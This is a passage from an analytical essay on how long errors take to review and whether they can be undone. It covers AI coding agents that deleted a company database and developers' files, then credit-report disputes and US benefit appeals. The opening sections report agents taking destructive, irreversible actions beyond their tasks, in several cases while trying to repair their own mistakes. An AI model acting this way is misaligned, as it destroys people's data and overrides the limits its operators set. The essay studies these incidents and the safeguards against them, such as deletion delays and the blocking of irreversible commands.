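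Early coverage treated the loss as permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that months of essential data were gone, and the OECD register's summary records "significant data loss". The register also gives the outage as 30 hours, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had been waiting for an answer from Railway. By then, his customers were already working again with the old backup.

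On Monday, 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The time to review was therefore about three days, almost all of it spent finding and restoring a copy. By then, Saturday's confusion at the rental counters could no longer be undone. PocketOS presumably also had to merge the recovered records with the bookings its customers had made on the old backup since the accident.

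### The copy the agent couldn't reach

Crane believed that the deletion had destroyed the backups too, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. He had good reason to think so, since Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. But Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, that the agent's request only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, in case a data centre fails.

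Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used, but the agent's token couldn't destroy it, even though the token gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens were available, but the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious. Crane had written that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access.

Another Railway customer had made a similar mistake 11 days earlier, apparently without an AI agent. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes by deleting one through Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands. The customer deleted the wrong one, which held the company's production data. A Railway employee replied that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. A bot later marked the request as solved because nobody had replied further.

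If Railway kept offsite copies for every customer, this customer's data may also have been recoverable. There could be technical reasons why it wasn't, such as a copy that was too old. But Railway, rather than the customer, decided how much effort was acceptable, and that may also have differed between the two cases because Crane complained publicly while this customer filed a support request.

### Which deletions had a 48-hour delay

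Before the accident, Railway already had a soft delete, which hid deleted data at once but erased it only after 48 hours. It applied when someone deleted a volume or a project in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems. But a request to delete a volume through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab confirms this, as does a reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* on Railway's customer forum. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned programmers that the command would "permanently delete the volume and all its data".

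The gap was therefore documented, and Railway's staff had explained it to a customer less than two weeks earlier. But when Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

Before the accident, Abdelwahab described Railway's deletion delay in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. When someone deletes a volume in the dashboard, the program checks that they are an administrator and requires a second proof of identity if the account has one set up. It then marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators. Any of them can cancel the deletion, which removes the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise, the program destroys the data on the disk when the time runs out. However, it deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't specify a delay.

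Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced that the same veto period now applied to volume deletions through the API. If it had applied a week earlier, Crane could have cancelled the deletion within minutes instead of waiting three days.

A soft delete works well for a production database because the data disappears from view immediately. The service fails, customers complain, and someone investigates while the data still exists. Deleting an archive that nobody opens causes no such failure, so the loss can go unnoticed until the window has closed. Weekends can also use up the window. If a company's staff are away until Monday, they will miss a 48-hour window that opens on Friday afternoon.

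Users can miss the notice that a deletion can still be undone. In an August 2026 case, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the software kept confirming a volume's deletion, but the volume stayed on the list. It was in its 48-hour window, and Railway had emailed a link to restore it. This customer wanted the volume gone, but someone who had deleted it by mistake would have had to find that email to know they could still restore it, because the volume didn't appear in the dashboard.

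The extension also left at least one way to destroy data without a delay. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in the forum thread *Production Data Loss* after replacing a volume that held production data. The reply was that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours, but a wiped one had "no path forward". Wiping empties the volume without deleting it. The customer may not have known there was a difference, and an agent could easily choose either method to clear space.

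If an agent changes records wrongly but leaves the volume in place, there is no deletion to cancel, so the customer needs a backup from before the change. Railway offers three backup schedules, each with its own expiry.

| Schedule | How long each copy lasts |
|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days |
| Weekly | 1 month |
| Monthly | 3 months |

Suppose a company uses all three and an agent corrupts some prices. If someone notices after three days, the company can restore a daily copy from just before the error. After ten days, the best copy may be up to a week older than the error. After four months, every backup contains the wrong prices. Restoring an old copy also discards everything people have entered since it was made, so noticing late does some harm well before the last good copy expires.

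### Later deletions with and without a surviving copy

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The account comes from one Reddit post, since removed, and TechRadar reported it as an allegation in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a developer who was working on software for analysing historical data on stock options. Claude Code was supposed to repair copies of the files and leave the originals unchanged. It completed ten of eleven repair tasks without problems. The last involved rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 folders that were links to the working files. While clearing out the old test environment, the agent followed the links and deleted the files they led to. It deleted roughly 55,550 files, of which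 only about 7,300 were supposed to be deleted. The agent had written the clean-up script itself, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French report.

The damage depended on where the links led, but a classifier given only this command might well have labeled it harmless, because emptying a test folder is routine and the copies in it are easy to recreate.

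When the task ended, the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, so he learned of the mistake very quickly. Interrupting the deletion would have saved some files, unlike in the PocketOS case, where a single request did all the damage. If the deletion ran at a steady pace, stopping it after 20 seconds would have saved about four-fifths of the files. But someone would have had to be watching and recognise that the clean-up was reaching the wrong folders.

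Discovering the loss quickly didn't help as it had for PocketOS, because the agent had also damaged the project's local Git data, which should have made recovery possible. Git's index survived and still listed thousands of file names, so anyone who checked only that list might have thought the files were safe, but the stored contents and history were gone. The script couldn't have reached a copy of the Git history on another machine, but it is unclear whether the developer had one or recovered the files some other way.

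The evidence for the other two accidents is weaker. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television series a few weeks before release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, months of work were lost and the series couldn't air, which suggests that no usable copy of the edit survived. If the raw footage survived, editors could recut the series into something close to the original, but they would miss the release date and have to be paid for several more months of work.

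In November 2026, an agent asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The professor reportedly recovered them from Dropbox's version history, but this is unconfirmed.

A synchronised folder is a poor backup on its own, because the service copies a deletion to every device. The files can be recovered from the version history, which keeps deleted and older versions on the service's own computers for a limited time. Even a short history is enough if someone notices the loss at once. Lecture notes are risky to protect this way, because a professor who teaches a course each spring might not open last year's notes for months, and the old versions could have expired by then.

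| Accident | Copy that survived | Outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database, April | One held by Railway | Data restored after three days | Founder and host agree on the recovery |
| Stock-option project, September | File names, but not contents, in local Git | Recovery unknown | One developer's removed post |
| Television edit, October | Apparently none | Months of work lost | Press report, hedged |
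| Law professor's notes, November | Dropbox's version history, reportedly | Files recovered, reportedly | Press report, recovery unconfirmed |

PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds and later recovered it, while the developer's data took more than ten times as long to delete and may be permanently lost. Recovery required a copy that the agent couldn't delete, and someone had to request it while it still existed. PocketOS also needed a host willing to search for it.

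An agent's attempt to correct its own mistake can itself destroy data. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. The PocketOS agent was also trying to fix something when it deleted the volume. Abdelwahab writes that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going. This is the impression of a company explaining its own accident, but it is a good reason not to let the agent making repairs erase old copies. Research systems such as STRATUS prevent this by rejecting commands that can't be undone.

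### What accident reports leave out

These cases don't show how often agents destroy data, because nobody knows how many deletions agents carried out over the same months or how many of those were mistakes. A developer who restores a folder within a minute has no reason to tell a journalist, so such recoveries are missing from the record and permanent losses probably look more common than they are. Some losses are missing too, because companies often prefer not to publicise them. The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April left only a short forum thread.

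First reports can also be wrong about whether a loss is permanent, and corrections rarely reach as many people as the original story. Someone classifying the PocketOS case the day after the accident would have recorded a permanent loss, but two days later would have recorded a recovery.

Accident reports also overrepresent mistakes that are easy to see. A missing database stops a business within minutes, and anyone who opens an empty folder notices that it is empty. An agent that enters a wrong price or sends a customer an incorrect refusal causes no outage, and the person harmed may not know that an agent was involved. Such an error could easily go unnoticed for longer than the 48 hours that would have been ample for PocketOS.

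## Records of credit report disputes

Americans find and contest many wrong entries in their credit files, even though such errors cause no outage. In 2021 they disputed about 112 million items with the three nationwide credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, according to a letter from Clyburn (2022) to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises them. Clyburn chaired a House subcommittee that was investigating the three companies.

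Credit report dispute records are useful because software does much of the reviewing, and the results of the review have changed a great deal while the legal deadlines stayed the same. The records don't measure how often AI systems err.

### The procedure in the statute

A dispute starts when a consumer tells a bureau that an item is wrong or incomplete. Under the U.S. Code, the bureau then has five business days to send the dispute to the furnisher (the lender or other firm that supplied the item), along with all the relevant information the consumer sent. The bureau must finish its check, called a reinvestigation, within 30 days of receiving the dispute. It may get a 15-day extension, but not if it has already found the item wrong or unverifiable.

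The bureau then corrects the item, deletes it, or keeps it because the furnisher has verified it. A consumer who loses the dispute can add a short statement to the file, and later reports that contain the item must note that the consumer disputed it.

The bureau may also stop investigating early if it reasonably decides that a dispute is frivolous, which includes a dispute with too little information to investigate. Within five business days, it must tell the consumer why it stopped and what information is missing.

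Even after deleting an item, the bureau may restore it if the furnisher certifies that it is accurate. The bureau must then notify the consumer within five business days. Clyburn's letter describes a woman whom lenders turned down because Equifax and Experian listed her as dead. Experian told her that it had updated her file, but less than a year later another lender turned her down for the same reason.

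Lenders can normally still see a disputed account and act on it during the check, although a furnisher that keeps reporting the account must mark it as disputed. Congress made an exception in 2018 for veterans' medical debt. If a veteran sends proof that the Department of Veterans Affairs is liable for the bill, the bureau must delete the debt without waiting for the furnisher to agree.

### Disputes as codes

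The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* says that in most disputes, the bureaus upload the consumer's dispute to an automated system, send the furnisher a two- or three-digit code, and accept whatever the furnisher answers. The centre campaigns for consumers and is suing to stop cuts at the CFPB, so its account isn't neutral. But Clyburn's figures confirm how much the bureaus rely on furnishers. In 2021, Equifax referred 62% of disputes to them, Experian 54% and TransUnion 80%.

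A short code can show a lender that someone denies owing a debt, but not why. A lender whose own records are wrong will confirm the error if it only checks the bureau's file against them. The CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises consumers to contact the company that supplied the information as well as the bureau. Debt collectors supply 13% of the accounts in credit reports, but 40% of disputes concern those accounts, according to a CFPB finding that Senator Brown (2023) cited.

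Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, told ProPublica (2026) that her credit reports included a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. The loan's account manager had confirmed that she didn't owe it. She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt, without addressing her documents, and left it on her reports. When she sent another dispute by certified mail, TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it believed the letter hadn't come from her. After nearly a year, she sued.

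Court rulings have made credit report errors harder to challenge. According to the National Consumer Law Center, some judges have excused bureaus from liability when the dispute is "legal", such as whether a signature on a loan binds the person named. In a Florida case, the court sided with a bureau and a card lender that kept a fraudulent debt on the victim's report even though the thief had pleaded guilty.

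Clyburn obtained the results of disputes for each item.

| Result in 2021 | Equifax | Experian | TransUnion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified as reported | 53% | 35% | 51% |
| Only undisputed information updated | Not listed | 12% | Not listed |
| Disputed information updated | 42% | 48% | 26% |
| Disputed information deleted | 5% | 5% | 24% |

The reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that are changed, depends on what counts as a change. Experian told the subcommittee that an "update" might only add a recent payment without correcting anything. Its reversal rate could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 52%. The figures also don't show how many of the verified items were wrong, because nobody outside the process checked them.

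### Thirty-two seconds for each item

In 2021, TransUnion had 171 people working on disputes and complaints, and consumers disputed 37,935,475 items with it. If each person worked 2,000 hours that year and they had handled every item themselves, the time available for each would have been

171 × 2,000 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 37,935,475 = about 32 seconds

Some of the 171 people also had other duties, so the real figure would be lower. TransUnion would have needed about 9,500 people to spend 30 minutes on each item, the time a careful check took in the earlier queueing example.

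Equifax and Experian reported the hours their staff spent on disputes. These give a better estimate of the time spent per item, about 69 seconds at Equifax and 21 at Experian.

The most likely explanation for such short times is that people never saw most of the disputes. Experian put the average staff time at about seven minutes per dispute, and at that rate its total staff hours would cover 1.9 million disputes. Equifax received about 14 million disputes that year, with an average of 2.6 items in each. If Experian's disputes averaged about as many items each, it also received about 14 million, and its staff worked on roughly one in eight.

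These figures exclude the time that furnishers' staff spent on disputes. A lender's employee may have checked an item carefully after the bureau forwarded it. The calculation shows only that the bureaus could not have examined most disputes themselves.

Staffing also fell. Equifax went from 1,300 people in 2019 to 1,040 in 2021, which it attributed to automation, while TransUnion went from 255 to 171. TransUnion told ProPublica it has since hired more people but wouldn't say how many.

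### How long an error can stand before anyone objects

The best-known measure of errors in credit reports comes from a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In that study, 26% of consumers who reviewed their reports alleged at least one potentially important error, according to Sandler's *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports* (2021). About 5% found errors whose correction would have moved them into a better credit score tier, which would probably have meant a cheaper car loan. The National Consumer Law Center gives the FTC's figure for verified errors as one in five consumers. An industry-funded study found somewhat fewer errors, although the FTC thought the study's design had probably discouraged people from disputing.

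In 2015, the FTC followed up with participants whose disputes had not ended as they wanted. Most still believed that some of the disputed information was wrong, and about half of those planned to stop disputing it.

Sandler's own study for the CFPB used the agency's credit panel, which holds about five million anonymous credit records from one bureau. He looked for accounts opened between 2012 and 2019 that the furnisher had flagged as disputed. The share of flagged accounts ranged from 0.5% for store cards to 2.1% for general credit cards.

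On average, these accounts had been in the credit file for more than two years before the flag appeared, with store cards averaging 741 days and student loans 1,026. The error itself may be more recent than the account. If a loan belongs to a stranger, the file is wrong from the first day, but a lender may record a false late payment on a two-year-old account a week before the borrower objects. The panel doesn't distinguish between these cases. Even so, the figures suggest that noticing an error can easily take longer than the 30 days the bureau has to check it.

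Discovering an error late also limits who can be told about the correction. The consumer can have the bureau notify only those who received the wrong report in the past six months, or two years if it was for employment, so the bureau doesn't have to notify a lender that refused a loan eight months earlier.

Sandler also found that dispute flags often lasted much longer than 30 days. His method exaggerates how common this is, because the panel records each file only once a quarter. A flag that lasts 30 days has about a one in three chance of appearing in a snapshot, while one that lasts a full quarter always appears. Furnishers may also leave a flag in place after finishing the investigation.

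After a flag appeared, credit scores rose by an average of 3 points for credit cards and 13 for student loans. But a tenth of the people who disputed an account gained more than 40 points, and another tenth lost 30 or more. Scores also change a lot in ordinary quarters, so the disputes may not have caused these gains or losses.

People with low credit scores were much more likely to have a dispute flag. Flags also appeared on 2.8% of car loans in mostly Black neighbourhoods, compared with 0.8% in mostly white ones. These groups may have more errors in their files. Sandler suggests they may also have more reason to check their reports, because lenders refuse them more often and must notify them when a credit report contributed to the refusal. If people usually find errors this way, the time to review starts only after they have lost the first loan.

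### Complaints to the regulator

A consumer whose dispute fails can complain separately to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and publishes data on how the company responded. The company has up to 60 days to give a final answer, compared with 30 for an ordinary dispute. From 2019 to 2021, the credit bureaus received at least 22 times as many disputes as the CFPB received credit reporting complaints.

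The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) counts almost 4.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting from January 2024 to June 2025. TransUnion and Equifax had each taken about 40 days to respond since 2022, while Experian had used nearly all of the 60 days it was allowed since early 2023. In the latest months, all three averaged more than 50 days.

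These are not the response times for statutory disputes. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a law firm's review, reports consumer complaints that reinvestigations took more than 30 days, but these are allegations and not measured times.

Since February 2026, consumers have had to click through notices before they can complain to the CFPB. One tells them not to file about a credit report until their dispute with the bureau is more than 45 days old and no longer pending, according to Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. An answer can take another 60 days, for a total of about 105. The borrower in the first section wrote to the bureau on day 70 and had her correction on day 122. If the bureau had wrongly verified the item instead, she could have complained around day 116 and might have waited until day 176 for an answer.

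The bureaus and consumers often disagree about whether there was an earlier dispute. About 90% of people who complained about an error or a failed investigation said they had already tried to fix it with the bureau. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of complaints and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian confirmed one even more often than consumers reported it. Consumers' behaviour alone cannot explain such large differences between the bureaus. The records are therefore not reliable enough for a rule that depends on whether someone has already disputed an item.

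A faster review isn't necessarily better, because one that ends in three days with a form letter corrects little. By late 2020, the credit bureaus were closing most complaints within a few days, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023). Relief, which usually means a change to the credit report, fell from nearly 25% of complaints in 2019 to under 2% in 2021. In 2022, the bureaus took longer than they had before 2020, and relief rose to nearly half of complaints at Experian and more than half at TransUnion.

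### The same deadlines with less relief

Relief rates later fell again at two of the three bureaus. According to ProPublica's March 2026 analysis of CFPB data, Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax had no similar decline.

The statute still gave the bureaus 30 days for disputes, and the CFPB still gave them 60 for complaints, but in February 2025 the CFPB's new acting director ordered a stop to nearly all of the agency's work. The agency dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion and froze investigations, although its case against Experian continued. Equifax had already signed a consent order, a legally binding settlement, a few days before the change of government. It had agreed to pay $15 million and to stop automatically dismissing repeated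 disputes from the same person, among other reforms.

ProPublica's comparison suggests that the threat of enforcement affected the results more than the deadlines did. It covers only three companies, which differ in other ways, so it doesn't prove this. The consent order didn't specifically mention complaints to the CFPB. TransUnion said it had changed how it handles complaints from third parties and now sends poorly documented ones to another internal channel. Experian didn't answer questions about its decline.

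The word "relief" is also unreliable, because the companies had been using different definitions of it, as the CFPB said in June 2026. In a set of 8,693 complaints from July 2022, Equifax labelled 53 of its responses as relief, but the text of 4,415 suggested that it had changed the consumer's report. Relabelling could explain some of Experian's fall in reported relief, but probably not all of it, because the CFPB's 2025 report found that Experian was also sending more administrative responses, which return a complaint without a full answer.

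Total corrections rose, with the three bureaus reporting relief in 1.3 million complaints in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025, an increase of about 60%. But complaints of all kinds roughly doubled over the same period, and most concerned credit reporting, so the share that ended in relief probably fell.

### Credit repair firms and bots

The bureaus say many complaints are illegitimate. Credit repair firms charge people to challenge negative entries, and some promise to remove accurately reported debts. Experian says it investigates "all legitimate" complaints. The CFPB now largely agrees with the bureaus. It has described its complaint system as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims", according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). It has also proposed cutting the staff who handle complaints by 40%.

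The CFPB received about 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2025, or 88% of all its complaints, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). In 2019 it received just over 150,000. Credit files are unlikely to have become nearly forty times worse in six years. The CFPB blames the increase on credit repair firms, social media influencers, and AI tools that can file on a person's behalf. If an AI agent can write a dispute in seconds, the number of disputes is no longer a good measure of the number of errors, and the queue grows for everyone.

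Most complaints come from real people, though a real person can still dispute an accurate debt. The CFPB classified only 7% of the complaints it received in 2025 as not actionable, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Companies confirmed a commercial relationship with the consumer and gave a substantive answer in about nine-tenths of the complaints the CFPB sent them.

A better test comes from 2020 and 2021, when the bureaus used strict screens to reject complaints they suspected came from third parties. Among complaints that received an individual reply, the bureaus reported relief in 14% while the screens were strict and in more than 56% after relaxing them. If the screens had removed mostly bad complaints, the first figure should have been higher than the second. The CFPB compared only replies by employees who had worked in both periods, so staff turnover doesn't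 explain the difference.

The CFPB concluded that the screens had rejected complaints that would probably have succeeded. That seems partly right, but by then the bureaus were also spending more time on complaints, which could have raised the relief rate on its own. The comparison is stronger evidence that the screens failed to identify good complaints than it is of how many they wrongly rejected.

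The screening criteria for ordinary disputes give another reason for doubt. Experian looked for letters with similar ink colours and fonts, and TransUnion looked for several envelopes of the same size and colour. The bureaus also rejected some complaints that used the CFPB's own sample letters. Equifax and TransUnion discarded at least 13.8 million disputes from 2019 to 2021 without investigating them, and nobody knows how many were valid.

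Bureaus also reach different conclusions about the same complaint. In July 2022, several thousand consumers sent all three bureaus the same description and attachments on the same day. Equifax appears to have made a change in 51% of cases, judging by the text of its responses, while TransUnion reported relief in 45% and Experian in 29%. Some of the difference probably arose because an error appeared in one bureau's file and not another's, but a consumer's chance of a correction may well depend on which bureau holds the error.

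The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* criticises the CFPB for announcing action against "abuse" without explaining how it will tell abuse from a real grievance. The June 2026 changes require people who file online to verify both an email address and a mobile number, which will stop some bots but also some people with errors in their files.

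### Losses that a correction can still reach

A correction after 30 days helps some people much more than others. A landlord with several applicants may let a flat within days, and an applicant rejected because of an error in their credit file can't get that flat after the error is fixed. A house seller may wait a few weeks for a buyer's loan before accepting another offer. Sheppard wanted to move with her disabled father into a more accessible home, but said there was "no way in the world" she could qualify for the purchase. If the bureaus delete the debt now, she can apply for another loan, but at current house prices and interest rates.

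A higher interest rate harms a borrower more slowly. Suppose a false late payment adds two percentage points to the rate on a $20,000 car loan. The borrower pays about $33 extra in the first month and a little over $130 extra during a four-month dispute. Once the file is correct, she can try to refinance at the lower rate. She won't get the extra interest back, and refinancing may involve fees, but she can still avoid most of the loss.

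Refinancing depends on the correction, though. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that the bureaus had wrongly deleted ten years of mortgage history from his file. Lenders then said he didn't have enough years of credit to refinance his home or his car. As in his case, deleting an item can be the error, so a bureau that removed every disputed item would harm people who lost a good payment record as a result.

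These are individual accounts, and they can't establish how much a bad credit mark reduces borrowing or earnings on average.

Under federal law, an employer who intends to reject a job applicant because of a credit or background report must first give the applicant a copy of the report and a written summary of their rights. The aim is to let the applicant point out a mistake before the decision is final. This is a kind of pre-execution hold, but the statute doesn't set a waiting period. Employers commonly allow about five business days.

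The employer's waiting period is too short for an ordinary dispute. The bureau may take five business days to forward the dispute to the furnisher, so the employer can lawfully refuse the applicant before the furnisher has heard about it. The statute lets a bureau skip some of its usual paperwork if it deletes the item within three business days, but a job applicant can't require the bureau to use this faster route.

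The notice can still help, because the applicant can go directly to the employer. If the report lists a conviction that belongs to someone with a different date of birth, the employer can quickly see the mistake and hire the applicant while the bureau is still checking. This works for errors that the employer can recognise from the documents. It would help someone like Sheppard less, because her employer would have to choose between her letter and three bureaus that had all verified the debt.

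A borrower doesn't get this chance. The lender's notice comes with or after the refusal, when the bureau's 30 days haven't even started.

### Errors that nobody disputes

All of these records except the FTC's study begin when someone disputes an item. Wrong items that nobody disputes don't appear in the bureaus' figures or the CFPB's, so we can't use either to calculate what share of errors is corrected within the window. We also can't calculate it by dividing the FTC's error rate by Sandler's rate of dispute flags, because the FTC counted people and Sandler counted accounts. Sandler also missed any dispute that the furnisher settled between two quarterly snapshots.

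The public also sees little of what happens after people do object. ProPublica notes that the bureaus don't publish how many consumers get help through their internal systems, which handle most disputes. Complaints to the CFPB are public, but they come from people who had already tried and failed to resolve a dispute, or said they had. These complaints may involve harder cases than the average dispute, or come more often from credit repair firms.

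Dispute records probably miss more of the errors that slightly raise a borrower's rate than of those that lead to a refusal. A person refused outright receives a notice, which gives them a reason to check their file. Someone who gets the loan at a slightly worse rate has less reason to check, and can go on paying for the error until the loan ends.

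## Records of benefit appeals

People who lose a benefit usually notice sooner than people who pay slightly too much for a loan, because the money stops arriving. Most of the time it takes them to get a review is spent waiting for a ruling. Officials made most of the decisions in these records, sometimes with the help of software.

### Two rulings on living without the money

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) dealt with New Yorkers who had lost their welfare payments or were about to. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his because he refused drug counselling. He said he didn't use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he sued, but the record doesn't establish whether he used drugs.

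Under the procedure the Court examined, the city gave recipients seven days to ask a more senior official to review a planned cut. They could send a written statement but could not appear in person. If the official agreed with the cut, payments stopped at once, and the recipient could then ask for a full hearing. State rules allowed ten working days to hold the hearing and another twelve to decide. Officials did not keep to these limits, as came out at oral argument.

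Recipients who won their hearing got back everything the city had withheld, but the Court held that this was not enough. Someone on welfare has no other income, so a wrongful cut can take away "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court added that a person who has to spend the day finding food is less able to appeal, which makes a wrongful cut less likely to be corrected.

The Court required an in-person hearing before welfare payments stop. It accepted that the government would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime, but thought prompt hearings and better use of staff could limit the cost. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to go on paying money it "never has owed, and never could owe".

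Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) declined to extend this protection to disability benefits. The ruling set out three factors that US courts still use to decide how much procedure the government owes someone before it takes something away:

1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk
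3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

On the first factor, the majority pointed out that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need. Nearly a quarter of disabled workers on these benefits also received a means-tested benefit, which did offer a hearing before payments stopped. On the second, the majority thought that doctors' reports settle most disability cases, so an in-person hearing would add less than it does when an official must judge whether someone is telling the truth. On the third, it expected that most recipients would ask for a hearing if payments continued until the ruling.

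Some evidence in the opinion supports the opposite conclusion. The wait for a hearing decision was more than a year, and a person who is too disabled to work can't take a temporary job in the meantime. In 1965, the median family of a disabled worker had an income of $2,836 and held $940 in cash, stocks and bonds, which would replace about four months of that income.

Back pay was available in both *Goldberg* and *Mathews*. The cases came out differently because the Court doubted that people in *Goldberg* could manage until it arrived, but believed that those in *Mathews* could. It treated the same loss of income as quickly becoming irreparable in *Goldberg* and as a debt the agency could settle later in *Mathews*.

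In *Mathews*, the Court let Eldridge sue before he had finished the agency's own appeals, partly because he had a plausible claim that back pay could not repair the harm of a wrongful cut. Nine pages later, the opinion describes his "sole interest" as receiving the money without interruption. The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, because the earlier one decided only whether he could sue, but the Court never explained how the claim of irreparable harm fit with its later description of his interest.

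### Deadlines within deadlines

*Mathews* set a constitutional minimum, and Congress later went beyond it for disability benefits. In 1983 Congress temporarily suspended the termination of these benefits during an appeal, and in 1990 it made the suspension permanent. The main rules for three kinds of benefit now differ a good deal.

| Benefit | Time to appeal | Time to decide | Does payment continue? | Deadline for asking that it continue |
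|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food assistance (SNAP) | 90 days | 60 days | Yes, on request, but not beyond the period for which the household was approved | Before the cut takes effect, often 10 days after the notice |
| Unemployment insurance | Varies by state, often 10 to 30 days | Federal standard of 60% within 30 days and 80% within 45 | Yes if the employer appeals against an award, no if the worker appeals against a refusal | None |
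| Disability benefits, when the agency finds that a recipient has recovered | 60 days at each stage | No fixed limit | Yes, on request, until a judge rules | 10 days after receiving the notice |
| Disability benefits, new applicants | 60 days at each stage | No fixed limit | No, because payments have not begun | None |

The last column matters most to someone whose rent depends on the benefit. A disabled worker who appeals on day 40 can still contest the decision, but without a good excuse it is too late to keep the payments going. Anyone who reads only the longer deadline on the notice could easily make this mistake. James Chilicky, who learned in hospital that his benefits were ending, would probably have missed a ten-day limit as well.

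The deadline to appeal is also shorter now. Eldridge had six months to ask for reconsideration, the first stage of a disability appeal, in which officials who did not make the original decision review the case. People now have 60 days. The shorter deadline reduces delays, but people who are ill or have trouble finding a representative are the most likely to miss it.

The unemployment rule treats two equally strong cases differently. A worker who is awarded benefits is paid while the employer appeals, but a worker who is refused goes without them while appealing, even if both appeals concern the same question, such as whether the worker quit or was fired. The first decision, usually the quickest and least thorough, determines who bears the financial cost during the appeal.

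### What happened to people while they waited

*Social Security Disability* (2020), by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, provides the best record of the wait itself. It covers about 9 million appeals that 7.9 million people filed from fiscal 2008 to 2019 (October 2007 to September 2019). All of them were adults whose applications for disability benefits the Social Security Administration had denied, so they had no existing payments that could continue during the appeal.

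Most people who appealed waited more than a year for a final decision. The median time from the original claim to the end of the appeal was 561 days for claims filed in fiscal 2010 and 839 days for claims filed in 2015, after the recession had brought in a wave of applications. Of the people who applied in 2015 and appealed, 41% still had no final answer at the end of fiscal 2017, and 10% had none a year later.

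Nearly all of the increase came from the wait for a hearing before a judge. The median wait rose from 396 days for people who asked for a hearing in 2011 to 687 days for those who asked in 2016. Reconsideration took a median of 110 to 120 days throughout. The Appeals Council, which can review a judge's ruling, also became slower, but few cases got that far.

Of the appeals that had ended by 2019, 49% led to an award of benefits. Many people stopped appealing after a loss. About 77% of those who lost at reconsideration asked for a hearing, 35% of those who lost at a hearing went to the Appeals Council, and 3.1% of those who lost every stage inside the agency went to a federal court.

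#### Deaths

Of the people who appealed, 109,725 died before a final decision, or about 1.2% of appeals. More than four-fifths of those who died were waiting for a hearing or for the Appeals Council. Their families could continue the appeal and sometimes collect the benefits owed, but the money came too late for the person who had needed it.

GAO had no information on causes of death and did not establish that waiting caused any deaths. Disability applicants are ill more often than other people, and in 2017 those waiting for a judge died at about two and a half times the rate of the general adult population, after adjusting for age and sex. But they died at only about a quarter of the rate of people whose claims the agency had approved early. In its first decision, the agency therefore seems fairly good at identifying the people closest to death, which makes a long average wait less harmful.

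People who applied when waits were longest were also more likely to die before a decision.

| Year of claim | Median wait | Died before a final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2011 | 572 days | 1.04% |
| Fiscal 2015 | 839 days | 1.57% |

This comparison gives little reason to think that each day of waiting had become more dangerous. The median wait was 47% longer for the later group and the share who died was 51% higher, which is roughly what one would expect if people died at the same steady rate and spent longer in the queue. The later applicants may also have been older. The comparison does not show that waiting is harmless either, because both groups waited well over a year. Testing whether delay causes deaths would require comparing people who waited with similar people who got a quick answer.

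Whatever the cause of death, someone with a valid claim who dies on day 600 of the wait has lost every month of support that the benefit was meant to provide, and no later ruling can give it back. This happened to more people in 2015 because the queue was longer.

#### Bankruptcies

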